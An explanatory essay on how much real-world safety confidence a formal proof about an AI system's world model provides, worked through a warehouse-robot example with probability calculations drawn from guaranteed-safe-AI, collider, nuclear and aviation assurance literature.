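# How much confidence in real-world safety a proof about a world model should give

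## What the proof establishes and what is left to judge

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a written requirement. Engineers apply it to software and microchips. They write the requirement and a description of the system in a formal language, and a computer checks, step by step, that the requirement follows from the description. The proof covers every case its premises allow, not just the cases somebody tested.

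Researchers have also proposed formal verification for AI systems that act in the physical world, where the proof's assumptions include a description of the world itself. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), formal verification provides "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions". Such a proof establishes an exact fact about a mathematical object, but someone still has to judge how likely the real system is to hurt a person.

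### The parts of a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches with three components. A world model mathematically describes the AI system's surroundings and how the system affects them. A safety specification formally states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier establishes that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, and produces a certificate that outsiders can audit.

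Their formal definition makes "relative to" precise. The system's policy π is the rule by which it picks an action from what it has observed so far. For every state of the world and every action, the world model *m* returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. The specification ψ gives each pair (π, *m*) a value between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. The system is guaranteed safe if the result lies in a permissible range. Because the value depends on both π and *m*, the same policy may get a different value with another world model.

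The proof needs a world model because safety depends on physical consequences. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding plan of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, pointed out that a specification about a program's inputs and outputs can capture some useful properties but no physical kind of safety. A specification can forbid collisions only if it refers to a mathematical object in which collisions can happen. Because that object is the certificate's "root of trust", Dalrymple wanted teams of people to audit it.

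Guarantees also differ in strength. The verifier may prove that a property always holds in the model, for instance that two machines never run at the same time. It may prove an upper bound on the probability of failure in the model. Or it may give an estimate that would converge to a correct bound given unlimited computing time, which leaves the figure uncertain even within the model.

Suppose a company runs robots in a warehouse where people also work, and software called the planner sets the robots' routes and speeds. The world model covers the floor plan, the robots' braking distances, how often their sensors miss a person, and how people may move about. The specification counts any collision between a robot and a person as a failure. A sound proof shows that, relative to this model, the probability of such a collision under the planner is at most 1 in 1,000,000 per shift, which is the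 proved bound.

### A conditional and a premise

The proof on its own supports no statement about the real warehouse. It supports a conditional, and the real-world conclusion needs a premise as well:

- If the world model is adequate, the probability of a collision is at most 1 in 1,000,000 per shift.
- The world model is adequate.

The premise is a claim about a building and the machines and people in it, and further proofs within the model will not establish it.

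*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024), a critique of guaranteed safe AI, uses the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs. Their proof did not cover the physical process of landing or a short circuit in the onboard computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software, so perfect software would still leave the other 80%. Dickson concludes that engineers can at best obtain guarantees about rough approximations of physical behaviour over short periods, and that figures for the real world are estimates.

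Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme that Dalrymple began, answered Dickson and others in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann grants that the guarantees are about a model and that no model represents the world perfectly, but argues that every strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the world that could be wrong, and that this one at least makes them explicit. Dickson seems right about the unconditional figure, since it is an estimate and calling it a guarantee is misleading. But an assessor who can separate the exact part of an estimate from the inexact part knows where to look for errors, which most estimates don't show.

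Dalrymple and colleagues make that separation in a footnote. Suppose the specification covers *n* steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a proof shows that the policy meets the specification relative to the model, then one should assign a probability of at least (1 − ε)^*n* to the policy meeting it in the real world. (Strictly, ε has to bound the chance of an error at each step given no earlier error.) With ε at 1 in 1,000 and 100 steps, this lower bound is about 90%. The calculation assumes the proof is flawless, so the remaining 10% comes entirely from possible errors in the model.

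### When a model is adequate

A model is adequate for a proved safety claim if any errors in the model do not make that claim false in the real world. The same model may therefore be adequate for one claim but not for another. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly say that how much detail a world model needs depends on the specification and the context of use.

A model can be false in many respects and still be adequate. Suppose the warehouse model allows any person to move in any direction at any moment, at up to 3 metres per second. Real warehouse staff stand still for much of a shift. But if the proved bound holds for every movement in the model, it also holds for the movements people actually make, as long as nobody exceeds 3 metres per second. Specialists call such a model a sound overapproximation. Ammann gives the example of a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees, which can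 be true without being exact. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend the technique for human behaviour in particular, because it may be impossible to build a model of people that is both readable and highly accurate. The model specifies a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier must prove that the specification holds for all of them.

A model can also be accurate on average but still inadequate. Suppose a model predicts the robots' braking distance to within a centimetre over a year, except on a strip of floor by the loading doors that gets wet when it rains, where it is badly wrong. If people cross that strip, the collision claim may be false. Zou (2026) separates prediction from assurance on similar grounds in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*. A model may learn from data that poor visibility goes with more collisions, but still be no guide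 to how safety changes when visibility deteriorates or a sensor degrades.

Whether a model is accurate enough also depends on its use. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation, and Ammann recounts that the hardest thing to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber. An approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. The approximation had no certified error bound, which doesn't matter in a game, but anyone relying on a safety proof that used it would need a reason to think the error was small enough.

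If the proof is correct, this definition makes the conditional almost trivially true, so only its premise, that the model is adequate, is open to dispute. A model can be inadequate without the system being dangerous. For example, a true collision rate of 2 in 1,000,000 would make the warehouse model inadequate but would worry nobody. An assessor therefore needs a separate figure for how likely harm is if the model is inadequate.

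Better modelling makes the premise easier to believe, but the proof still depends on it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from black-box simulators up to models proven to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics. They note that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not settle whether a given molecule is toxic to humans, because that depends on facts about human cells that people have to learn by observation.

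### How a system with a proof can still do harm

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, a software engineer and critic of the approach, distinguishes the property people want, the specification, the implementation and reality, and sees a substantial difficulty in each gap between them. An assessor who has a proof can still be wrong in three ways: the proof may be bad, the specification incomplete, or the world model wrong.

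A proof may contain an error that a faulty checking program misses, or it may concern an older version of the planner than the one the robots run. Engineers have good remedies for these problems. Checking a proof is mechanical, even when finding it can take enormous effort. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a checker needs a few hundred lines of human-written code, which several people can read in full, and Dalrymple planned for a checker that has itself been formally verified. A little doubt remains even then, and Ammann (2026), in the second version of *Safeguarded AI*, describes stored theorems as true "modulo the proof checker and its axioms".

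Specifications can omit harms. The warehouse specification counts collisions between robots and people, so a robot that hits a rack and knocks a pallet onto someone has not violated it. Dalrymple and colleagues expect more problems of this kind with open-ended systems such as chatbots. "Harm" is vague, and a formal proxy that matches it well in normal situations may stop matching it once a system optimises for the proxy.

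The world model may also be wrong. The sensors may miss people more often than the model assumes, or a new forklift driver may be faster than any driver it includes. Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified systems that attackers broke by compromising physical properties of the underlying hardware. Verification has also succeeded in practice. Ammann cites seL4, the formally verified core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

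An incomplete specification and a wrong world model can overlap. If the warehouse model contains no pallets that can fall, no specification written in its terms can forbid a pallet from falling. But the two kinds of error are found in different ways. A second checker can catch a mathematical mistake, and an experienced safety engineer can read a specification and ask what is missing. An error in the world model can be found only by comparing the model with the world, often in conditions that nobody has yet met, and the proof contains no information about it. This imbalance gets worse as proofs become easier to produce. Ammann observes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

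If the warehouse proof and its checker are sound, and the specification covers every harm that matters, all the remaining doubt is about the world model.

### Uncertainty in the world and uncertainty about it

Suppose the model gives each sensor a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing a person in view. The proved bound accounts for this randomness in the world (aleatory uncertainty), but not for our uncertainty about whether 1 in 10,000 is the right figure (epistemic uncertainty).

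If a robot carries two sensors that each miss a person once in 10,000 times, and they fail independently, both will miss the same person once in 100 million times. If a cloud of dust can blind both at once, the figure may be nearer 1 in 10,000. A proof that assumes independence is valid in either case.

Modellers can include some epistemic uncertainty in the model. They can specify a range of failure rates instead of a single rate, say from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2,000, and require the verifier to prove the bound for every rate in the range. This makes the model more likely to be adequate, but it usually leads to a weaker bound or a more conservative planner. The assessor still has to believe that the true rate lies within the range.

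A similar distinction applies to the numbers an assessor reports. "At most 1 in 1,000,000 per shift" is a limit on the probability of harm. The claim that the real planner stays within this limit is either true or false. Confidence in a claim is the assessor's subjective probability that it is true, and doubt is one minus confidence. Every shift relies on the same world model, so if the model is inadequate on Monday, it will also be inadequate on Tuesday unless conditions in the warehouse change. An assessor with 95% confidence in the model therefore does not expect trouble on 5% of shifts.

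### Assurance cases

Safety engineers usually set out reasoning of this kind in an assurance case, or safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Under the international standard ISO/IEC 15026, as quoted in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), the case should be "a reasoned, auditable artifact" that supports a top-level claim and includes the evidence and explicit assumptions behind it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe its purpose as "justifiable confidence in the truth of a claim" in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024). The claims are about the system and its environment, and they can themselves state probabilities (Bloomfield and Rushby, *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, 2024). For example, a case can include the claim that the probability of a collision is at most 1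 in 10,000 per shift, and an assessor can then state how confident they are that this claim is true.

In the warehouse's assurance case, the proof is one piece of evidence. Another part of the case is the sideclaim that the world model is adequate, a condition that must hold for us to soundly conclude from the proof that the real warehouse is safe.

### The warehouse figures

The full set of figures for the warehouse is below. All of them are inventions, chosen for easy arithmetic.

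| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Probability of hitting a person, per shift, if the model is adequate (the proved bound) | at most 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Doubt about the model | 5% |
| Probability of hitting a person, per shift, if the model is inadequate | 1% |
| The same probability for an unverified planner, even with an adequate model | 0.5% |
| Target, per shift | 1 in 10,000 |

The proved bound is a hundred times better than the target. With an inadequate model the planner is a hundred times worse than the target. An unverified planner misses the target by a factor of 50 even when the model is adequate, so the proof is worth having. Whether it is enough depends on the other figures, and an assessor can work through them in this order:

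1. Add up the risk with an adequate model and the risk with an inadequate one, each weighted by its probability, and compare the total with the target.
2. Find grounds for the 5%, or replace it with a better figure.
3. Follow that doubt through the assurance case to see how much confidence reaches the top-level claim.
4. Look for a second line of argument that does not depend on the same world model.
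5. Revise the figures as the robots complete shifts and as monitors compare the model with what happens on the floor.
6. Decide whether the doubt that remains outweighs the proof, and whether the robots may run.

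## Adding up the risk with and without an adequate model

The warehouse planner has one level of risk if the world model is adequate and another if it is not. An assessor doesn't know which of the two applies, so the figure to compare with the target is their average, weighted by how likely each case is. Write H for "a robot hits a person during the next shift" and M for "the world model is adequate". M is either true or false, so the law of total probability gives

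P(H) = P(M) × P(H | M) + P(not M) × P(H | not M),

where P(H | M) means the probability of H given that M is true. The proof shows that P(H | M) is no higher than the proved bound. Substituting it, and writing doubt for P(not M), gives an upper limit on the real-world risk:

risk = (1 − doubt) × proved bound + doubt × risk if the model is inadequate.

With the warehouse figures, the two terms are:

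- Model adequate: 0.95 × 0.000001 = 0.00000095
- Model inadequate: 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005

The two terms add up to 0.00050095, or about 1 in 2,000 per shift, which is five times the target of 1 in 10,000. The second term, the model risk, makes up 99.8% of the total. A stronger proof would hardly change the result, because even a proved bound of zero would leave a risk of 0.0005.

The true collision rate in this warehouse is either at most 1 in 1,000,000 or somewhere near 1 in 100, so no one will ever observe a rate of 1 in 2,000. That total combines uncertainty about which rate is true with the chance events of a single shift. It is still the right number for deciding whether to run the next shift, because the decision has to be made before anyone knows which rate is true.

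### A calculated probability depends on its argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, applied the same formula to scientific reports on catastrophes. Suppose a report puts the probability of some disaster at one in a billion. Its authors may have made a mistake that nobody has noticed, so they have really calculated the probability of disaster given that their argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A is the soundness of the argument, the reader needs

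P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Even if a report concludes that a disaster is impossible, so that P(X | A) is zero, P(X) can still be above zero because the argument may be flawed.

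The adjustment matters only when the calculated probability is very low. It might double a risk of 0.001%, but it would move a risk of 10% only to 10.001%. Ord and colleagues add that the stakes must be high, because an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire does not justify the analysis. In the warehouse, the adjustment is 1 in 2,000 per shift, which is large enough to matter when a person may be hurt, even though the stakes aren't planetary.

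Risk analysts commonly divide their doubts into model uncertainty (whether the structure of the model is right) and parameter uncertainty (whether the numbers in it are right). Ord and colleagues find this too crude, since it leaves no place for a slip in the calculation or for a failure of the scientific theory behind the model. They split the argument into theory, model and calculation instead:

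P(argument sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given an adequate theory) × P(calculation correct).

The last factor is unconditional because they assume that whether a calculation is correct does not depend on whether the model is adequate. They too call a theory or model adequate if it is accurate enough for its purpose, even if it is not strictly true.

History has examples of all three failures. A calculation error caused NASA to lose the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999, when one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. They understood the underlying physics, but their model left out lithium-7 reactions that supplied most of the energy. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was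 wrong because the theory behind it was incomplete. Nobody yet knew about radioactive decay, which heats the planet from within.

A machine-checked proof can bring the calculation factor very close to one, which is a real gain in a long argument, but it doesn't change the theory and model factors. In the warehouse, the theory would include the general physics of braking, and the model would include this particular floor and these particular robots. The 5% doubt has to cover both the theory and the model.

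Ord and colleagues also looked for evidence of how often arguments are flawed:

- **Retractions.** Journals retracted about 6 in 100,000 of the biomedical papers in one large database. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a lower limit on serious flaws, many of which never lead to a retraction.
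- **Drug doses.** Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of administrations, although lives depend on it. Risk analysts are probably more careful and have more time, so Ord and colleagues suggest about 1 error in 1,000 simple calculations.
- **Published statistics.** In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, roughly 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and transcription.

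These rates come mainly from medicine, and none of them measures how often a world model fails in a way that matters. But they make it hard to believe, without special evidence, that a long argument about the physical world has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake.

### The collider case

Ord and colleagues tested their method on particle accelerators. Some critics feared that high-energy collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert ordinary matter into more strangelets.

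In an influential 1999 analysis, physicists assessed the strangelet risk from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Cosmic rays produce similar collisions in space. If those collisions made dangerous strangelets, stars would eventually absorb some of them and explode, so the observed rate of supernovae limits how common such strangelets can be. The physicists put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

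Their argument took around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

The safety case for RHIC did contain a flaw. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival so far is poor evidence of safety, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. They corrected for this effect and put the risk from accelerators below 1 in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original figure. Experts had missed a serious gap in an important safety argument, but a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. This affects how much risk to assign to the possibility that an argument is flawed.

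For the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, the main worry was black holes. A 2008 safety analysis found no significant risk but gave no probability. Ord and colleagues therefore worked backwards from the stakes to see what the two unknown figures would have to be:

1. The destruction of the Earth would be at least as bad as 6.5 billion deaths.
2. Suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. Then P(X | not A) × P(not A) must be below about 1.5 in 10 million.
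3. Suppose that the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, which they considered a generous assumption after RHIC.
4. Then the probability of disaster, if the argument is flawed, must be below 0.15%.

They thought it "overly bold" to assume such a low figure without a substantive argument for it. They offered the numbers as an illustration and did not predict a disaster. They concluded that the safety report should not be the final word, and that an interdisciplinary group should estimate the missing quantities.

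The conclusion depends mostly on the fourth step, which is the weakest. When a safety argument fails, a reader falls back on whatever they would have believed without it. Someone who already thought there was only a one-in-a-million chance that a collider could destroy the planet would calculate 0.0001 × 0.000001 × 6.5 billion, or 0.65 expected deaths, which is far below the limit. Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea what this probability should be. They are right that the report needed to address it, but they argue for more analysis on the grounds that nobody has done so, and they give no reason to think the probability is high. The warehouse assessor has more evidence, because robots have operated in other warehouses and their accident records provide some evidence of what happens when a planner's assumptions are wrong.

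### Objections to the method

In general, doubt about an argument could lower the estimated risk as well as raise it, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. But if the calculated probability is one in a billion, practically any other value is higher. In the warehouse, an inadequate model is defined as one that makes the proved claim false, so the risk must then exceed the proved bound.

Another worry is that doubt can never be eliminated, because any new argument might also be flawed. One reply is that a second, independent argument still reduces the doubt, and that a small remaining doubt can be acceptable once someone has weighed it against the stakes.

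Critics have also said that the method would prohibit everything, since no one can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible mechanism by which it could, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel. This answer is reasonable for pencils, but it relies on background knowledge of mechanisms to limit P(X | not A). Defenders of the collider could appeal to the same kind of knowledge, and physicists would then have to judge how much it limits the risk in that case.

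Finally, the method can be applied to doubts about the method itself. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and that readers should take reports at face value. The report's one-in-a-billion estimate then becomes 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in 10 million. That is a tenth of the estimate their method gives, but still a hundred times the report's figure.

### The same sum in nuclear and aviation safety

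Safety engineers use the formula too. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, call it "chain of confidence" reasoning and write it as

R = P_ok × R_ok + (1 − P_ok) × R_¬ok.

P_ok is the probability that the assurance argument is correct, R_ok is the risk if it is correct, and R_¬ok is the risk if it is not. The cited source is an annex of the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Dependability Assessment of Software for Safety Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2018), a publication on how to assess the software that protects nuclear power plants.

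The terms divide up the possibilities differently from those in the warehouse formula. An incorrect argument can still have a true conclusion, as happened with RHIC, whereas an inadequate model, as defined here, always makes the proved claim false. An assessor can use either division as long as both figures come from the same one.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that some assumption in the warehouse model is false, but only a quarter of such errors would break the collision claim. The chance that the model is inadequate is then 5%. If the risk of a collision with an inadequate model is 1%, multiplying the two gives 0.0005. The assessor could also start from the 20%, but the collision risk is then only about 0.25%, because three quarters of the errors are harmless. The result is again 0.0005. Multiplying 20% by 1% would give 0.002, which is four times too high.

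Aviation has a similar problem. Regulators want catastrophic failures to be so rare that no amount of testing before deployment could demonstrate it, and for complex designs they accept thorough design and checking as grounds for the claim. Some of these claims later turn out to be false. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, mention the Boeing 737 MAX, and consider a new system for which engineers claim a failure probability of at most 1 in a billion per demand. If assessors have 99% confidence in the claim, and are sure that the probability is no worse than 1 in 1,000 even if the claim is false, the bound on the risk is

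0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵.

That is ten thousand times the claimed figure. Bishop and colleagues note that demonstrating an even lower failure probability with the same confidence would not reduce the risk in early operation.

In a talk the following year, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) gave a hypothetical example. If 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most 1 in 10 million per flight, but the other 10% have a probability of 1 in 100, then someone boarding a new model with no further information accepts a risk of up to about 1 in 1,000. Strigini also pointed out that safety analyses often contain material that would support a weaker "backup claim", for example that the accident probability is at most 1 in 10,000 even if the main claim is false. This material would be superfluous if the main claim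 were certain, but when there is doubt, it limits the second term. If the airliner's backup claim held for sure, the passenger's risk would drop from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000, with no change in the main claim or in anyone's confidence in it. *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2025) likewise finds that evidence for even modest levels of safety can improve the bound during early operation.

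### When nobody can say how bad a wrong model would be

The 1% risk with an inadequate model is often the hardest figure to defend. An assessor may be able to state their confidence in a claim but have no idea how far off the claim might be. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, worked out the most pessimistic answer for this case.

They considered a system with some probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails when called upon, as when a reactor's protection system has to shut the reactor down. An expert believes with confidence 1 − x that this probability is below y, and will say nothing more. The worst case follows in four steps:

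1. The true failure probability is an unknown number between 0 and 1. The expert's probability that the system will fail on the next demand is the average of this number over everything the expert considers possible.
2. The expert has placed a weight of 1 − x somewhere between 0 and y. The average is highest if all of that weight is at y.
3. The remaining weight, x, lies between y and 1. The average is highest if all of it is at 1, meaning that the system fails every time.
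4. The highest possible average is therefore (1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

This is the central formula with the risk in the bad case set to 1. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed the result in 2011 in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. They pointed out that the doubt x and the claim y play the same role, so the bound on the risk can never be smaller than the doubt.

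The consequences are severe. Suppose that an expert wants to show that the chance of failure on the next demand is at most 1 in 1,000:

| Failure probability the expert can argue for | Confidence needed in that argument |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.91% |
| Zero | 99.9% |

Even a proof that the system never fails would require 99.9% confidence in the proof's assumptions. For a target of 1 in 100,000, the expert would need more than 99.999%. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would express such confidence, or that others would believe them if they did. In the warehouse, 5% doubt about the world model and a proved bound of 1 in 1,000,000 give a worst-case risk of about 5% per shift, 500 times the target. To meet the target under this rule, the assessor would need about 99.99% confidence in the world model.

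Engineers used a looser version of this reasoning before anyone worked out the mathematics. When the UK licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s, its software-based protection system was supposed to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant's safety case then found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a second layer of protection, and the regulators accepted that figure. According to Bishop and colleagues, people at one stage seemed to argue that because they were reasonably confident of 1 in 10,000, they could claim 1 in 1,000 and treat it as true. Under the worst-case rule, that argument requires 99.91% confidence in the 1 in 10,000 figure, but nobody had clearly stated how confident the assessors were. Extensive statistical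 testing later supported the 1 in 1,000 figure directly.

Bishop and colleagues call the rule "disappointing" and too conservative to be of practical use when it rests on prior beliefs alone, though the bound improves quickly once the system has worked without failure for a while. The problem is the third step, which, applied to the warehouse, assumes a 5% chance that the robots will hit somebody on every shift. No one believes that, and one shift without a collision would rule out that possibility.

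Real beliefs are usually less extreme than the worst-case rule assumes. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 safety experts to judge a protection function from a published nuclear case study. Three had strong doubts and gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that it would fail on fewer than 1 in 100 demands. But when the researchers averaged over the full range of the nine experts' beliefs, the remaining doubt raised the expected failure rate to 1 in 100, right at the limit. The worst-case rule would have given about 11 in 100.

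An assessor could also defend a limit on the size of the error. Bloomfield and colleagues mention that one might be sure a claim is wrong by a factor of 100 at most, but warn that this is harder to defend than the worst case. If that limit held for the warehouse, the risk would be at most 0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.0001, or about 6 in 1,000,000, which is well within the target. The invented figure of 1% would mean that the proved bound is off by a factor of 10,000. With the same proof and the same 5% doubt, the warehouse's risk per shift could therefore be 6 in 1,000,000, 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 20, depending on how much risk the assessor can justify assuming when the planner's model is wrong.

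### From one shift to many

These totals are for a single shift, demand or flight, but the company wants to run its robots for years. If the risk were independent from shift to shift, a total of 0.0005 per shift would give a 39% chance of at least one collision in 1,000 shifts.

Bishop and colleagues warn against this kind of calculation because it treats the doubt about the model as independent from one demand to the next. The assessor should work out the two cases separately and average them at the end. If the model is adequate, the chance of a collision in 1,000 shifts is at most about 0.1%. If it is inadequate, a collision is almost certain, and about ten are expected if nobody stops the robots. The weighted average chance of a collision is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1, or about 5%. Both methods give an expected number of about 0.5 collisions, but these are concentrated in the one case in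 twenty where the model is inadequate.

The (1 − ε)^*n* rule from the footnote by Dalrymple and colleagues covers a different case, in which the model can go wrong at any step. The chance of getting through *n* steps without a model error is the chance of no error at step 1, times the chance of no error at step 2 given none at step 1, and so on. If each of these factors is at least 1 − ε, their product is at least (1 − ε)^*n*.

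The rule needs the condition about earlier errors because limiting the chance of an error at each step separately is not enough. Suppose there are two steps, each with a 10% chance of an error, and the errors never occur together. The chance of no error is 80%, but the rule would give 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. If the first step has no error, the chance of one at the second step rises to about 11%, which breaks the condition.

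An assessor who cannot justify the condition can add up the chances of error instead. The probability of at least one error in *n* steps is never more than *n*ε, however the errors are related, so the probability of none is at least 1 − *n*ε. Bloomfield and Rushby use the same "sum of doubts" for claims in an assurance case that may be correlated. The two methods give similar results when *n*ε is small. Over 100 steps with ε at 0.001, the sum gives 90%, slightly less than the product. Over 1,000 steps, the product gives 37%, but the sum provides no assurance because its lower bound is 0%.

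Both numbers are lower limits, and the true probability depends on how the errors are related. If each of the 1,000 steps has a 0.001 chance of a model error, the possibilities include:

| Relation between the errors | Chance of no error in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| No two errors ever occur in the same run | 0 |
| Errors are independent | 0.37 |
| The model is wrong at every step or at none | 0.999 |

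A wrong braking distance belongs in the last row because the error is the same on every shift. Using the warehouse's 5% doubt as ε would therefore be a mistake, since under the rule the model would have less than a 1% chance of staying adequate for 100 shifts. Changes in the building are closer to the middle row. A new type of forklift might arrive in any week, or the floor might wear smooth. If such changes had a 1 in 10,000 chance per shift of making an adequate model inadequate, the probability that the warehouse's model was adequate at the start and stayed adequate for 1,000 shifts would be 0.95 × 0.9999^1000, or about 86%. The assessor's doubt would have grown from 5% to 14%, even though the planner and its proof had not changed.

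## Estimating the chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters

The warehouse total of 1 in 2,000 per shift came from two invented numbers, a 5% chance that the world model is inadequate and a 1% chance of a collision if it is. An assessor of a real system has to estimate both. Some of the doubt about a model concerns things the modellers know they don't know, such as how often a wheel slips, and measurements can reduce it. The rest concerns things nobody thought to include. For those, an assessor can only look at how often similar models have failed and ask people who know the system.

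### Proving safety for a family of models

Suppose the warehouse robots occasionally lose grip when they brake, and nobody knows how often. The modellers can leave the slip rate in the world model as an unknown, θ. Each value of θ gives a slightly different model, and the verifier looks for the values at which the collision claim holds. Polgreen, Wijesuriya and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Experiment Design for Data-Efficient Verification of Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, call these values the feasible set. They use PRISM, a program that checks properties of probabilistic models, to express the result as a formula in the unknowns, which gives them blocks of values where the property holds and blocks where it fails. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed safe AI covers such families of models, since it allows a guarantee to refer to one world model, a set of them, or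 a probability distribution over them.

Once the feasible set is known, the remaining question is a statistical one. Haesaert, Van den Hof and Abate (2015), in *Data-driven and Model-based Verification*, write the confidence that a real system S satisfies a property ψ, given measurements Z, as

P(S satisfies ψ | Z) = ∫ f(θ) p(θ | Z) dθ.

Here f(θ) is the probability that the model with parameter θ satisfies the property, and p(θ | Z) is the posterior distribution, which describes what the assessor should believe about θ after seeing the data Z. If the property either holds or fails at each θ, then f is 1 inside the feasible set and 0 outside it, so the integral is the posterior probability that θ lies in the feasible set.

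For the slipping robots the calculation is short:

1. The verifier proves the collision bound for every slip rate up to 2%.
2. Engineers brake a robot 200 times and see no slip.
3. Before the trials, the assessor treated every slip rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely (a uniform prior). At a slip rate of θ, the chance of 200 trials without a slip is (1 − θ)^200, so the posterior density is 201 × (1 − θ)^200.
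4. The probability that θ is above 2% is therefore 0.98^201, or 1.7%.

With no slips in 200 trials, the assessor can be 98.3% confident that the slip rate is in the range the proof covers. One slip would have reduced this to 91.2%.

The remaining doubt also depends on the prior. A uniform prior counts as two imaginary trials, one with a slip and one without. *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* (2026) treats the number of imaginary trials as a setting, and the fewer there are, the more the real data count. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, counts as half a trial with a slip and half a trial without. After the same 200 trials, it would leave 0.4% doubt instead of 1.7%. An assessor should report both figures if the decision depends on the difference.

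Engineers can also choose trials that bear on the property. If safety depends on grip in tight turns, they learn little from braking on a straight aisle. Polgreen and colleagues automate this choice by picking the actions whose results would most help confirm or refute the property. *Data-efficient Bayesian verification of parametric Markov chains* (2016) reports that, in experiments, a forerunner of their method needed about a tenth of the data that standard statistical model checking needed for the same confidence. The standard technique tests the property on sample runs and doesn't use what engineers already know about the system.

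If the verifier stopped at 2% only because the proof became too hard, the robots might also be safe at 3%, so the 1.7% is an upper limit on this part of the doubt.

### Fitting the model's margins to recorded runs

An assessor who distrusts priors can use a different method. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, start from an engineer's existing model and add margins of error to its inputs, disturbances and measurements. They widen the margins just enough for the model to cover every recorded run of the real system. A theorem then limits how often a new run will fall outside the model. With *n* recorded runs and *d* adjustable margins, the model covers a new run with an average probability of at least

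1 − *d* / (*n* + 1).

The pendulum model has five margins, so models fitted to 500 runs cover at least 99% of new runs on average. For the one model actually fitted, the confidence that it covers at least 95% of new runs is above 99.9999%. Raising the 95% to 98% at the same confidence takes about 1,160 runs. On recordings from an industrial robot arm, models fitted to 200 runs covered about 98% of runs not used for fitting.

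These percentages are far from the proved bounds they would have to support. The pendulum would need about five million recorded runs for the formula to give a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of an uncovered run. An uncovered run is not necessarily dangerous, so the warehouse could meet its target with less coverage. But the method alone cannot show that a world model is as reliable as the proof.

The experiments also show that a model can be adequate for one claim and useless for another. Some of the fitted pendulum models only had to contain the pendulum's measured angle at each moment. They did so in 99% of new cases, but could not reproduce any complete new sequence of angles. They would be good enough for a proof that the pendulum never swings past a certain point, but not for a proof about the order of events.

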